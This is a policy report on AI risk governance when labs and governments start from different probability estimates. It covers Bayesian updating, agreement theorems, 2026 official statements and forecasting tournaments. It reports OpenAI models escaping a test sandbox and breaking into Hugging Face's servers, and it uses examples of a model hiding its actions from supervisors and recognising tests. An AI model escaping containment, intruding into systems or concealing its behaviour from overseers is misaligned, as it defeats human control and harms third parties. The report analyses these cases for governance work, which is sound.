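# Governing AI when labs and states hold persistently different priors about risk

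## What it means to disagree about AI risk at the level of priors

The companies that build advanced AI and the governments that regulate it disagree about how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe, which in this debate usually means mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Experts also disagree widely. 钟 (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary under the name Zhong Yan on the website of a Chinese Communist Party journal, contrasts two experts' views. Geoffrey Hinton, a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, put the chance of AI getting completely out of control at 10 to 20%. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the idea of an AI takeover comes largely from people projecting their own behaviour onto machines.

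Officials and negotiators still have to secure safety arrangements from parties who differ this much. An official might want companies to test their models before release, or a negotiator might want two governments to report accidents to each other or slow down together. The natural plan, settling the facts before the policy, works if the parties differ because one has seen something the other hasn't. If they started from different probabilities, they can read all the same documents and still disagree widely, so the official or negotiator needs a plan that doesn't depend on their agreeing.

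### One warning sign, two conclusions

A party's prior is the probability it gives to a claim before seeing some piece of evidence, and its posterior is the probability it gives after taking that evidence into account. Bayes' rule is the standard way to get from the prior to the posterior, and it is easiest to follow by counting cases.

Suppose two parties are judging whether a new line of AI systems is dangerous. The confident party starts with a 1% probability that it is, and the worried party starts with 20%. Then, in a test, a model hides what it is doing from the people supervising it. The parties agree on how strong this evidence is, because both accept that a dangerous line of systems would produce it 80% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time.

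Out of 1,000 cases, the confident party expects 10 to be dangerous, 8 of them with the sign, and 990 to be safe, 99 of them with the sign. Of the 107 cases with the sign, 8 are dangerous, so its posterior is about 7.5%. The worried party expects 200 dangerous cases, 160 of them with the sign, and 800 safe ones, 80 of them with the sign. Its posterior is 160 out of 240, or about 67%.

Neither party has made a mistake. In the form that gamblers use, Bayes' rule is

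posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio measures how much more often the sign appears if the danger is real (here 80% against 10%, so 8). The confident party goes from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 8 to 99. The worried party goes from 1 to 4 to 2 to 1. The worried party's odds were about 25 times the confident party's before the test and they are about 25 times as high after it. In percentage points the gap has grown, from 19 to 59.

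More evidence eventually helps. If further signs of the same strength arrive, each independent of the last, the confident party reaches 39% after the second and 84% after the third. But if both parties would stop work at 50%, the worried party stops after the first sign and the confident party after the third, and they disagree about policy in the interval. It may also be that only the catastrophe itself would be strong enough evidence to move the confident party.

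Parties have a common prior if they started from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have observed since. In that case, the 1% and the 20% must come from different experience, and the agreement theorems of economics and logic rule out a lasting open disagreement under certain conditions. One of those conditions is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If a lab emails a test result to a ministry and the minister reads it, both sides know the result, but the lab may not know that the minister has read it. If someone reads the result aloud with both sides in the room, it becomes common knowledge. Parties that started from different probabilities have differing priors, which economists call "heterogeneous priors", and their estimates can still differ after they have shared all their evidence.

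A prior is a belief held before seeing a particular piece of evidence, and it may already reflect earlier evidence. The worried party's 20%, for example, may come from things it saw last year. Nobody can trace a ministry's or a company's opinion back to a state of no evidence. For practical purposes, it seems enough to treat any disagreement that remains after the parties have shown each other everything they can as a difference in priors.

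### Priors, information and interests

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. They got onto the internet, inferred that the platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong sees this as AI getting out of control because the United States pays too little attention to safety. Hugging Face's chief executive drew nearly the opposite lesson. *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？*, a commentary by the Chinese science writer Fang (2026), reports that the executive thinks people exaggerate the danger and that he compared AI companies talking about it to an air-conditioner salesman talking about global warming.

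This disagreement could be any of several kinds, which look the same from outside. The two may have had different expectations of how machines behave, in which case the break-in moved each of them from a different starting point. They may also know different things. Fang writes that OpenAI's staff were unaware of the attack until Hugging Face told them, so for a while the victim knew more than the company whose models had carried it out. And they want different things. Hugging Face distributes models that anyone can download, and strict rules might hurt it. A writer for a Party website has reasons to criticize American policy whatever the models did.

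An official who confuses differences in information, priors, and interests or values will choose the wrong remedy. If the parties have different information, the remedy is disclosure and inspection, since the gap should close once both have the same information. If they have different priors, much of the gap will remain after disclosure, so the arrangement has to be worth accepting by each party's own estimate of the risk. If they have different interests or values, they could agree exactly on the probability and still want opposite things, so the remedy is to change what each stands to gain or lose.

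Confusing beliefs with interests is the easiest mistake to make, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let p be a party's probability of catastrophe, V the value of winning the race to build the technology, and D the party's loss in a catastrophe. Suppose that going ahead brings V if there is no catastrophe and a loss of D if there is, and that stopping brings nothing. Going ahead then looks worthwhile when (1 − p)V is greater than pD. Suppose two parties both put p at 5% and V at 1. One sets D at 10, so it expects 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 from going ahead and does so. The other sets D at 100, perhaps because it gives weight to future generations, so it expects 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 and stops. An observer might conclude that the first party thinks AI is safe and the second thinks it is dangerous, even though both assign the same probability to catastrophe.

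Something like this divides Anthropic, a leading American lab, from Beijing. Both have named loss of control as a serious risk. But Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, also argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, because AI could let such a government repress its citizens on a new scale. Even if both sides adopted the same p, they would still disagree about who should lead.

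A purer difference in priors is harder to find. One candidate is the argument between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and plans for a slowdown. On 30 November Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and that pausing development was neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, answered the next day that getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown, and that the best course was to pause research and development as soon as possible. The two sides share much of the evidence and worry, and differ mainly in how hard they expect it to be to make a superintelligent system safe. But their disagreement may not come only from priors, because Amodei sees internal results that Lifland doesn't and runs a company with competitors.

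A negotiator can test why parties disagree about AI risk. She can ask each party to write down in advance what observation would change its estimate and by how much, then show it the relevant evidence and see whether its estimate changes. She can also offer to cover a party's losses from slowing down and see whether it still objects. If neither makes a difference, the objection probably rests on a prior. A party that expects these questions can prepare its answers, so the results are only suggestive.

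### What governments and labs said in 2026

President Trump was the most openly unworried of the main parties. On 21 September he insisted that "robots" would not be attacking humans any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). The next day he told the United Nations that he would encourage AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence", rather than rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). His main argument was that stronger regulation could let China overtake America, and that the nation that leads in AI "wins", according to a wire story in ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). On 24 September, before a summit with Xi Jinping, he posted that he wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is" and added "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning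 the Department of Justice (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

By November, Trump's position had become harder to interpret. In Shenzhen on the 19th, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later he said that he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes that remark and another, "It may be too super." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower agreement, that AI should not take major military action on its own, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that American labs needed to keep their technological lead.

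Chinese official texts sounded more worried. The strongest warning appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the challenges of global AI governance. Writing under the name Qing Yuan, 青 (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not expect, which could even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. But jacquesthibs points out that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that the author doesn't call for slowing down. The essay gives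 as much space to developing countries' lack of computing power and to American export controls.

The heads of two leading American labs went further than either government. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists loss of control among the serious risks and calls for slowing the rate at which models improve. Amodei also warned that large groups of AI agents acting on their own could take control of the internet, perhaps within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer", in a statement reproduced in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that his company had slowed its development before and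 would do so again.

People who worked for these labs had already warned of the danger. A few days before Amodei's essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, decided to leave the industry and accused them of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Fang writes that an Anthropic manager responsible for safety agreed with a departing researcher's warning and put the chance of human extinction at about 10%. He contrasts them with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who both thought the danger was exaggerated and saw no need to slow down. The Chinese lab Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, whose impression is that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

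The probability figures here come from individuals. These statements by Trump, Bessent and the *Qiushi* author contain no probabilities, so anyone who assigns a value of p to Washington or Beijing is guessing from their tone.

The tone may also be strategic. Trump gains from sounding unworried before a negotiation, since a man who doesn't fear the race can't be pressed to make concessions to end it. Roytburg observes that Xi's language lets Beijing pose as the responsible party, and adds that rich companies can most easily meet the requirements of the safety regime Anthropic and OpenAI propose. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* similarly argues that the race story serves the technology companies that tell it. The day after Trump's inauguration, for example, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him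 that America must win "the AI War". Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai discuss Anthropic's proposal for a pause as part of the company's long-term positioning.

None of this proves that anyone is insincere. Amodei could believe everything he says and still profit from it. Actions that go against the speaker's interests are better evidence of belief than speeches, so Altman's claim to have slowed down previously is more informative than his call for international rules. Private diplomacy is also useful evidence. In the same week that Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security.

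### Who can compel whom

A state can compel a lab on its own territory by demanding documents, fining the company or forbidding a product. American controls on model releases are a recent example. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a commentary by Zhou Li (周, 2026), mentions two other kinds of leverage. Bessent has pushed leading AI companies to discuss putting about 5% of their shares into a vehicle the government chooses, and the Defense Department has labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. So when a lab and its government disagree about p, the government can act on its own estimate and make the lab follow without persuading anyone, within the limits that courts and politics set.

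The usual picture of a worried regulator facing a confident company was partly reversed in the United States in the autumn of 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked governments for shared rules and the president publicly rejected the idea. The more confident side had the power to compel, and a worried lab in that position can slow only itself. According to an argument that Fudan University attributes to Anthropic, a lab that stops alone falls behind its competitors without achieving the safety it wanted.

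Nobody holds that power between states. No court or police force can hold Washington or Beijing to an agreement, so it lasts only as long as each government, judging by its own beliefs, prefers it to having none. In *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan insists that sovereign states have the right to choose their own model of governance, but concedes that they rank fairness, safety and development so differently that talks drag on without a decision. Qing Yuan recommends beginning with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. The US and Chinese leaders did agree on a channel for AI safety in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

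A government's relations with its own labs and its relations with other governments depend on each other. If Beijing promises Washington that Chinese labs will slow down, the promise is credible only because Beijing can make them do it, and the same is true of a promise from Washington about American labs. A government that declines to use its power over its own labs therefore has little to offer other governments.

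States can still put pressure on one another. The United States restricts the advanced chips that China may buy, and in November the Commerce Department extended the rules to computing power that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres. This pressure makes it harder for the other side to refuse, but it doesn't change what that side believes, and that side can look for a way around it. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of the chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own.

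## When sharing evidence brings two parties to the same probability

If a lab and its regulator, or two governments, shared everything they know about AI risk, whether their estimates would then agree depends mostly on whether they started from the same prior. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have studied this problem since at least the 1960s. They weren't writing about AI risk, so the examples involving labs and ministries are this report's own.

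### Aumann's theorem

In the best-known result, Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if they have seen quite different evidence and neither knows what the other saw.

Aumann thought that two people who trust each other make their posteriors common knowledge by telling each other what they are. The proof also requires that both know that they share a prior and that both update by Bayes' rule, and that neither has taken in false information.

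The proof starts with a list of the possible states of the world. Each party's information sorts these states into groups. The party knows which group contains the true state but can't tell the states within that group apart. P is the smallest set of states that both parties commonly know to contain the true one. It consists of whole groups under either party's sorting.

Suppose it is common knowledge that the first party's posterior for an event E is 30%. Then that party would hold 30% in every one of its groups inside P. An average of 30%s is 30% whatever the weights, so the probability of E given P is 30%. If it is also common knowledge that the second party's posterior is 20%, the same reasoning makes the probability of E given P 20%. But with one prior between them, E has only one probability given P. In symbols, if p is the common prior and q₁ and q₂ are the two posteriors,

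q₁ = p(E and P) / p(P) = q₂.

If the parties have different priors, each has its own p, and the two ends of the equation no longer have to match.

Economists use similar reasoning in the no-trade theorem about financial markets, and the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay use it to question whether two states would go to war merely because each expects to win.

### Announcing estimates in turn

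Real parties seldom start with common knowledge of each other's estimates, so they have to reach it by talking. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis studied the simplest way to do this, in which the two sides take turns announcing their current probabilities, and each updates on the other's announcement before making its own.

Suppose a new AI system could be in any of four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and is dangerous in states 1 and 4. Party A can tell whether the state is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4. Party B can tell only whether it is state 4. The true state is 1.

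A knows that the state is 1 or 2, one of which is dangerous, so A says 1/2. B learns nothing from this, because A would have said 1/2 in states 3 and 4 as well. B knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so B says 1/3. In state 4 B would have said 1, so B's answer makes it common knowledge that the state isn't 4. A already knew this and says 1/2 again. If A had known instead that the state was 3 or 4, B's answer would have left only state 3, which is safe, and A would have said 0. B therefore learns that the state is 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2.

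A gave the same number twice, and only the second time did it tell B anything.

Aumann used these four states to show that two parties can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Before anyone speaks, A can work out that B's estimate is 1/3, and B can work out that A's is 1/2. But B can't rule out state 3, where A would not know whether B's estimate was 1/3 or 1. The estimates aren't common knowledge yet, so they can differ.

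Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that the exchange always ends in agreement if the parties have a common prior and each one's information sorts the possible states of the world into finitely many groups. But according to the abstract of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, for any number of steps there is a case where both sides repeat the same conflicting probabilities until the last step and then agree. Two delegations that restate their positions at every meeting are probably stuck, but the repetition alone doesn't prove it. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) argued more generally that any finite conversation is a rational dialogue in some context, so a transcript alone can't show that two parties have different priors.

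Parties who reach agreement by exchanging only their probabilities can also end up with a much worse estimate than they would get by pooling their evidence. Suppose A and B each see a different toss of a fair coin and want to know whether the two tosses match. Each says the probability is 1/2, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other. If they had described their tosses, both would have known the answer. The same could happen to a lab that knows how a model behaved in a test and a ministry that knows the test had a flaw, if they exchange only their overall estimates of the danger.

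A probability on its own also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In another of Aumann's examples, two people treat every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and each tosses it privately. Someone who sees a single head puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and so does someone who sees three heads and a tail. If the second person then reports 1/3, the first can't tell whether that estimate is based on one toss or many. They can still reach agreement by repeatedly announcing revised estimates, but it would be easier to say how many tosses they had seen.

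### The same exchange with different priors

A still thinks the four states are equally likely, but B now gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.25, and each knows the other's prior. Before receiving any information, A puts the probability of danger at 0.5 and B puts it at 0.35. The exchange then runs as follows.

| Speaker | Same priors | Different priors | What becomes common knowledge |
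|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | Nothing |
| B | 0.33 | 0.13 | The state isn't 4 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | The state is 1 or 2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | Nothing more |

With different priors, A ends at 0.5 and B at 0.2, and they stay there because neither has anything left to disclose. Both know that the state is 1 or 2, but A thinks the two are equally likely, while B thinks state 2 is four times as likely as state 1. The gap of 0.3 is twice the original because the exchange eliminated states 3 and 4, whose probabilities they had agreed on.

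Hellman (2012), in *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors*, proved a limit on how far apart two parties can remain when their priors are nearly the same. Hellman considers all the priors that could have led to each party's present beliefs and finds the closest pair, one from each party. The prior distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between those two priors across all states. If the parties' posteriors are common knowledge, they can't differ by more than this distance. When the distance is zero, the parties have a common prior and the result reduces to Aumann's.

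In the example, only states 1 and 2 remain possible after the exchange. A gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and B gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The two parties differ by 0.3 on each state, and half the total difference is 0.3, which equals the gap that remains. The original priors over all four states are only 0.15 apart by the same measure, so using them would understate the gap. Parties that looked close before an investigation can end further apart, so a negotiator has to apply the limit to the states that are still possible.

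The limit also gives a minimum difference between priors when a disagreement remains. If two governments have shown each other all their evidence, and both openly acknowledge a gap of 30 percentage points between their probabilities, their priors over the remaining possibilities must be at least 0.3 apart.

Parties whose priors differed in the past don't always end up openly disagreeing. Hellman gives an example with eight states. One player at first considers states 7 and 8 likelier than the others, and the other considers each of states 5 to 8 three times as likely as each of states 1 to 4. The first then learns whether the state is in 1 to 3, in 4 to 6, or in 7 and 8, and the second learns whether it is in 1 to 4 or in 5 to 8. Within each group, the player considers every state equally likely, so both players now hold the beliefs they would have held if they had started by giving all eight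 states the same probability. They therefore can't end up openly disagreeing. Their priors differed only on questions that their own information has since answered.

### How little talk is needed

One might suspect that people with a common prior fail to agree simply because they know too much to go through it all. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, began with this conjecture and found that it was wrong. Let ε be the gap that the parties will tolerate and δ the chance they will accept of ending up with a larger one. Then

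1/(δε²)

messages are enough, however much each of them knows. To get within 10 percentage points of each other with a probability of 90%, they need at most 1,000 messages. To get within 25 points with a probability of 75%, they need at most 64.

The reason is that learning spreads estimates out. A party at 50% before a test might be equally likely to be at 20% or 80% afterwards. The square of its estimate was 0.25 before the test, and the average of the two possible squares afterwards is 0.34. Aaronson showed that while the parties have at least a δ chance of being more than ε apart, each message raises the higher of their two average squares by more than δε². Since no estimate exceeds 1, neither average square can, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

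The parties don't have to send their estimates. Each can send just "high", "low" or "medium", depending on how its estimate compares with that of an outsider who has the same prior and has heard the conversation so far. The number of messages still grows in proportion to 1/(δε²), though the multiplier in Aaronson's proof is about 3,000.

Working out what to say is harder. Aaronson gives a procedure for parties with limited computing power, but the time it takes grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he admits it isn't practical. The probability of success is also relative to the shared prior, so if both parties start from the same wrong picture of the world, the result doesn't guarantee that they will agree in the actual world.

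Aaronson also describes how odd a conversation between people with a common prior would be. Bob says the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 is 5%, and Alice answers that it is 90%. If they have a common prior and trust each other, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she shouldn't expect him to move only slightly out of politeness. If a regulator tells a lab that the risk is 30% and expects the lab to move only from 2% to 3%, she evidently doubts either that they have a common prior or that the lab will believe her.

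### When evidence makes opinions merge

Different priors might not matter much if enough evidence keeps arriving. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two parties watch the same stream of data indefinitely, and each gives some probability to everything the other thinks possible, their predictions about the whole future of the stream converge. Mathematicians call this condition absolute continuity. It can also hold in only one direction, as QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains. If the confident party allows for everything the worried party thinks possible, but the worried party doesn't do the same in return, only the worried party can be sure that their predictions will merge.

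The condition rules out dogmatic priors. If a lab gives danger a probability of exactly zero, no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds, which are zero. Evidence can still raise a probability that starts at one in a million.

However, the theorem is about predictions of further data, and governments want to know about the underlying tendencies of the model that produces the data. Two parties could come to agree exactly on how often a model will fail next year's tests and still disagree about whether it would try to escape human control if it had the chance.

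When the parties know how to read the evidence, agreeing about the data leads them to agree about the danger. The worried party and the confident party who saw a model hide what it was doing agreed on how strong that sign was, so enough such signs would have brought their probabilities together. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, studied what happens when the parties are slightly unsure how strong the evidence is.

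One of their examples is easily adapted to tests of an AI system, each of which comes out "dangerous" or "safe". The first party is almost certain that the tests are right about 70% of the time, and the second is almost certain that the figure is about 75%. Both allow a tiny chance that the tests mean nothing. One party starts with a 1/3 probability of danger and the other with 2/3. They watch an unlimited number of tests together.

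Suppose 70% of the tests come out "dangerous". The first party expected this rate from a dangerous system, so it becomes nearly certain of danger. The second party expected 75% from a dangerous system and 25% from a safe one. After so many tests, chance can't explain the difference, so it concludes that the tests are uninformative and returns to its prior. If 75% come out "dangerous", the second party becomes nearly certain of danger and the first returns to its prior. If 60% do, both return to their priors. Whatever the results, at least one party returns to its prior, and in the limit their probabilities differ by at least 1/3. Before the tests begin, each party is nearly certain that it will learn the truth and that the other will not.

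Scientists and officials do react to surprising data in this way. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and residue at three sites would probably be conclusive. If the inspectors find it everywhere in the country, they start to suspect their instruments. A perfect record in AI safety tests could have the same effect. Ten passes are reassuring, but after ten thousand without a failure, a worried official might suspect that the model can recognise when it is being tested.

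Whether the lasting gap between the parties closes as they become more certain about how to read the evidence depends on how much probability they give to frequencies far from the one they expect. If that probability falls away very fast, as in a normal distribution, the gap disappears as their uncertainty shrinks. If it falls away slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, a substantial gap can remain however small the uncertainty becomes. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that when the uncertainty is small, the parties can come very close, stay there for a long time, and later grow apart. A few years of converging estimates would therefore be encouraging but wouldn't show that the agreement will last.

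Shared evidence can even increase disagreement. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), an earlier version of this work, proves that if the parties don't exclude any possible reading of the signals, their disagreement is bound to grow for some pairs of priors. Its example is the argument over whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, in which people who believed that it did presumably took contrary reports from inspectors and journalists as biased. One reason to doubt a signal is that somebody may have produced it to influence you, and that doubt would be reasonable whenever a company tests its own product or a government reports on its own laboratories.

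### Whether rational parties can start from different priors

If rational people always had a common prior, any disagreement left after full disclosure would be a sign that someone had made a mistake. The economist John Harsanyi took roughly this position. According to Aumann, he held that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann was less sure, noting that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily, so his own theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view. But he didn't consider this conclusive, since people who disagree may suspect each other of the kinds of systematic error that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented.

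The economist Robin Hanson defends the stricter view in a blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. He observes that most intellectuals regard disagreement as perfectly rational and are surprised to learn that, in theory, it often isn't. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, a paper quoted by Econlib, he and Tyler Cowen argue that someone else's opinion sums up everything that person knows, and that this summary is powerful enough to remove any difference due to information.

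Their case against differing priors, which Aaronson retells, is about where priors come from. If two people say they simply have different priors, something must have caused the difference, perhaps their careers, friends or kindergarten teachers. But these are experiences, and the two presumably had the same prior before them. If the cause turns out to be their genes, Aaronson asks how much confidence you should have in an opinion when you know you would hold the opposite one with other genes.

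An official may be pessimistic about AI because she used to investigate air crashes, while a lab's managers are optimistic because they spent their careers releasing software that did no great harm. She needs a reason to think her experience is the better guide. She may have one, since air crashes and AI catastrophes are both rare and severe. But once she states that reason, the managers can examine it.

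On the other side, Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that people have their own preferences but not that they have their own probabilities. The standard theory of rational choice, from the statistician Leonard Savage, derives both separately for each person. On this view, a rational person has consistent probabilities and updates them properly, but can start from different probabilities than another rational person. Morris also thought the strongest argument against common priors might be that apparently rational people disagree in public, which would be impossible if the assumption held.

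A defender of common priors can answer that such people are less rational, or less candid, than they appear. He can also object to comparing priors with preferences. If one person likes tea and another coffee, neither is wrong, but a probability is a guess about the world, and some guesses are better than others.

Morris's side has a good answer to the argument from origins. The argument works only if the two people had the same prior at some earlier time, which Aaronson explicitly calls an assumption in his retelling. Anyone who doubts common priors will doubt that assumption too. Another economist, Faruk Gul, questioned whether a common prior means anything when the parties never went through a stage of having no information, and a Chinese ministry and a Californian company certainly never shared such a stage.

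Hellman's work suggests a way around Gul's objection, because it treats a common prior as a fact about the parties' present beliefs, so applying it doesn't require reconstructing their past. When the number of possible states is finite, the parties' beliefs are consistent with a common prior if and only if there is no bet for which it is common knowledge that they all expect to win.

The dispute is unresolved, but someone designing a safety arrangement probably doesn't need to settle it. Hanson's argument gives each party a reason to hold its prior less firmly. A government may not do so, though, and nobody can make it give up a prior just because it can't explain where the prior came from.

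### Telling a gap in information from a gap in priors

To help find the source of a disagreement, a negotiator can ask each party to give, along with its estimate, how likely each important piece of evidence would be if the danger were real and how likely if it were not. Dividing the posterior odds by the likelihood ratio then gives the prior odds. For the two parties who saw the model hide what it was doing, this would turn posteriors of 67% and 7.5% back into priors of 20% and 1%. They gave the same likelihoods, so their disagreement came entirely from their priors.

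The parties should state their probabilities and likelihoods before they exchange evidence, and again afterwards. Suppose a lab puts the risk from its new model at 5% and a ministry puts it at 30%. If the ministry reads the lab's test results and drops to 6%, the gap was due to information it lacked. If it stays near 30%, the parties can use its likelihoods to see why. The ministry may accept that the tests are informative but have started from a much higher prior. Or it may think a dangerous model would have passed just as easily, in which case the parties disagree about how to read the evidence, and more tests of the same kind won't help.

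If the parties disagree about how to read the tests, they could try them on systems whose condition they already know. Acemoglu and colleagues don't propose this remedy, but their analysis suggests it. If engineers build a model to conceal a dangerous habit, and the tests catch it nine times out of ten, both sides have a figure they can use. A sceptic could still say that a real danger would look different from a planted one.

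Another check for a common prior uses only questions about estimates. B gives its probability, A says what it expects B's answer to be, B says what it expects A to have said, and so on. A second sequence starts with A's probability instead. The economist Dov Samet proved that, with finitely many states, there is a common prior if and only if the two sequences settle on the same number for every quantity the questions could be about. Hellman extended the result to some infinite cases. In the four-state example with equal priors, both sequences settle at 0.5. When B has a different prior, the sequence that starts with A's estimate stays at 0.5, while the one that starts with B's goes 0.13, 0.13, 0.28, 0.28, 0.33 and on towards 0.35.

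A real ministry could sensibly answer only the first few of these questions. Even so, no finite number of answers could rule out a common prior, because if the parties agree about what is possible, a theorist can always construct one that fits the answers. The first two or three answers are still useful, because a lab that badly misjudges what the ministry thinks probably doesn't know what the ministry has seen.

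All these checks can mislead if a party hides evidence. Suppose a safe model passes a certain test 90% of the time and a dangerous one passes it 50% of the time. The ministry starts with a 30% probability that the model is dangerous, and the lab reports one pass. If the ministry knows that the lab ran the test only once, its estimate should drop to about 19%. But if it believes that the lab ran the test five times and would report only a pass, its estimate should drop only to about 29%, because even a dangerous model has about a 97% chance of passing at least once in five runs. An observer might mistake the ministry's lack of information about the other four runs for a stubborn prior. If the model passed all five and the lab proved it, the ministry's estimate would drop to about 2%.

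When a lab withholds test results, the ministry can't tell how much bad news to infer, because there can be innocent reasons for secrecy. Labs also keep results secret to protect their methods from competitors, and governments do so to protect their spies. Without such reasons, a lab with five passes would want to show them all, so if it showed only one, the ministry could take its silence about the other four as bad news.

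Parties can also fake disagreement or agreement. A lab that wants to avoid inspection can claim that it has shared all its evidence and still disagrees. A government that wants a quick deal can pretend that the evidence persuaded it. It would help if the lab had to register every test before running it and an auditor whom both sides trust could compare the register with the results. Until the auditor has done this, a negotiator who hears that the lab "just has a different prior" should ask to see any tests the lab has not shared.

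## Testing whether disagreements about AI risk shrink

Since 2022, a few research groups have measured whether people who disagree about AI danger move closer after hearing each other's arguments. Mostly, the participants have moved very little. They were forecasters, academics, engineers and podcast guests, so the results apply only indirectly to a disagreement between a ministry and a lab.

### Four months of forecasting and eight weeks of argument

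The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Roughly half were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate or nuclear war, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on general questions. They worked through 172 questions in four stages and wrote out their reasons. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. At the end, the AI specialists still thought extinction from AI this century was much more likely than the superforecasters did, though the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

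The blogger Scott Alexander suggested the innocent explanation that many participants had perhaps never met the arguments about extinction before, and might not have absorbed them in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. The Institute's next project gave people more time on the one subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The participants were eleven "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two specialists) and eleven "concerned" specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested the concerned participants. Everyone read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for the sources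 of the disagreement.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. The definition excludes a world where AI systems permanently control several billion living people.

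| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

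The gap shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but argument doesn't explain all of the change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI had begun to receive from politicians and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. The median of a group of eleven is also just the middle person's answer.

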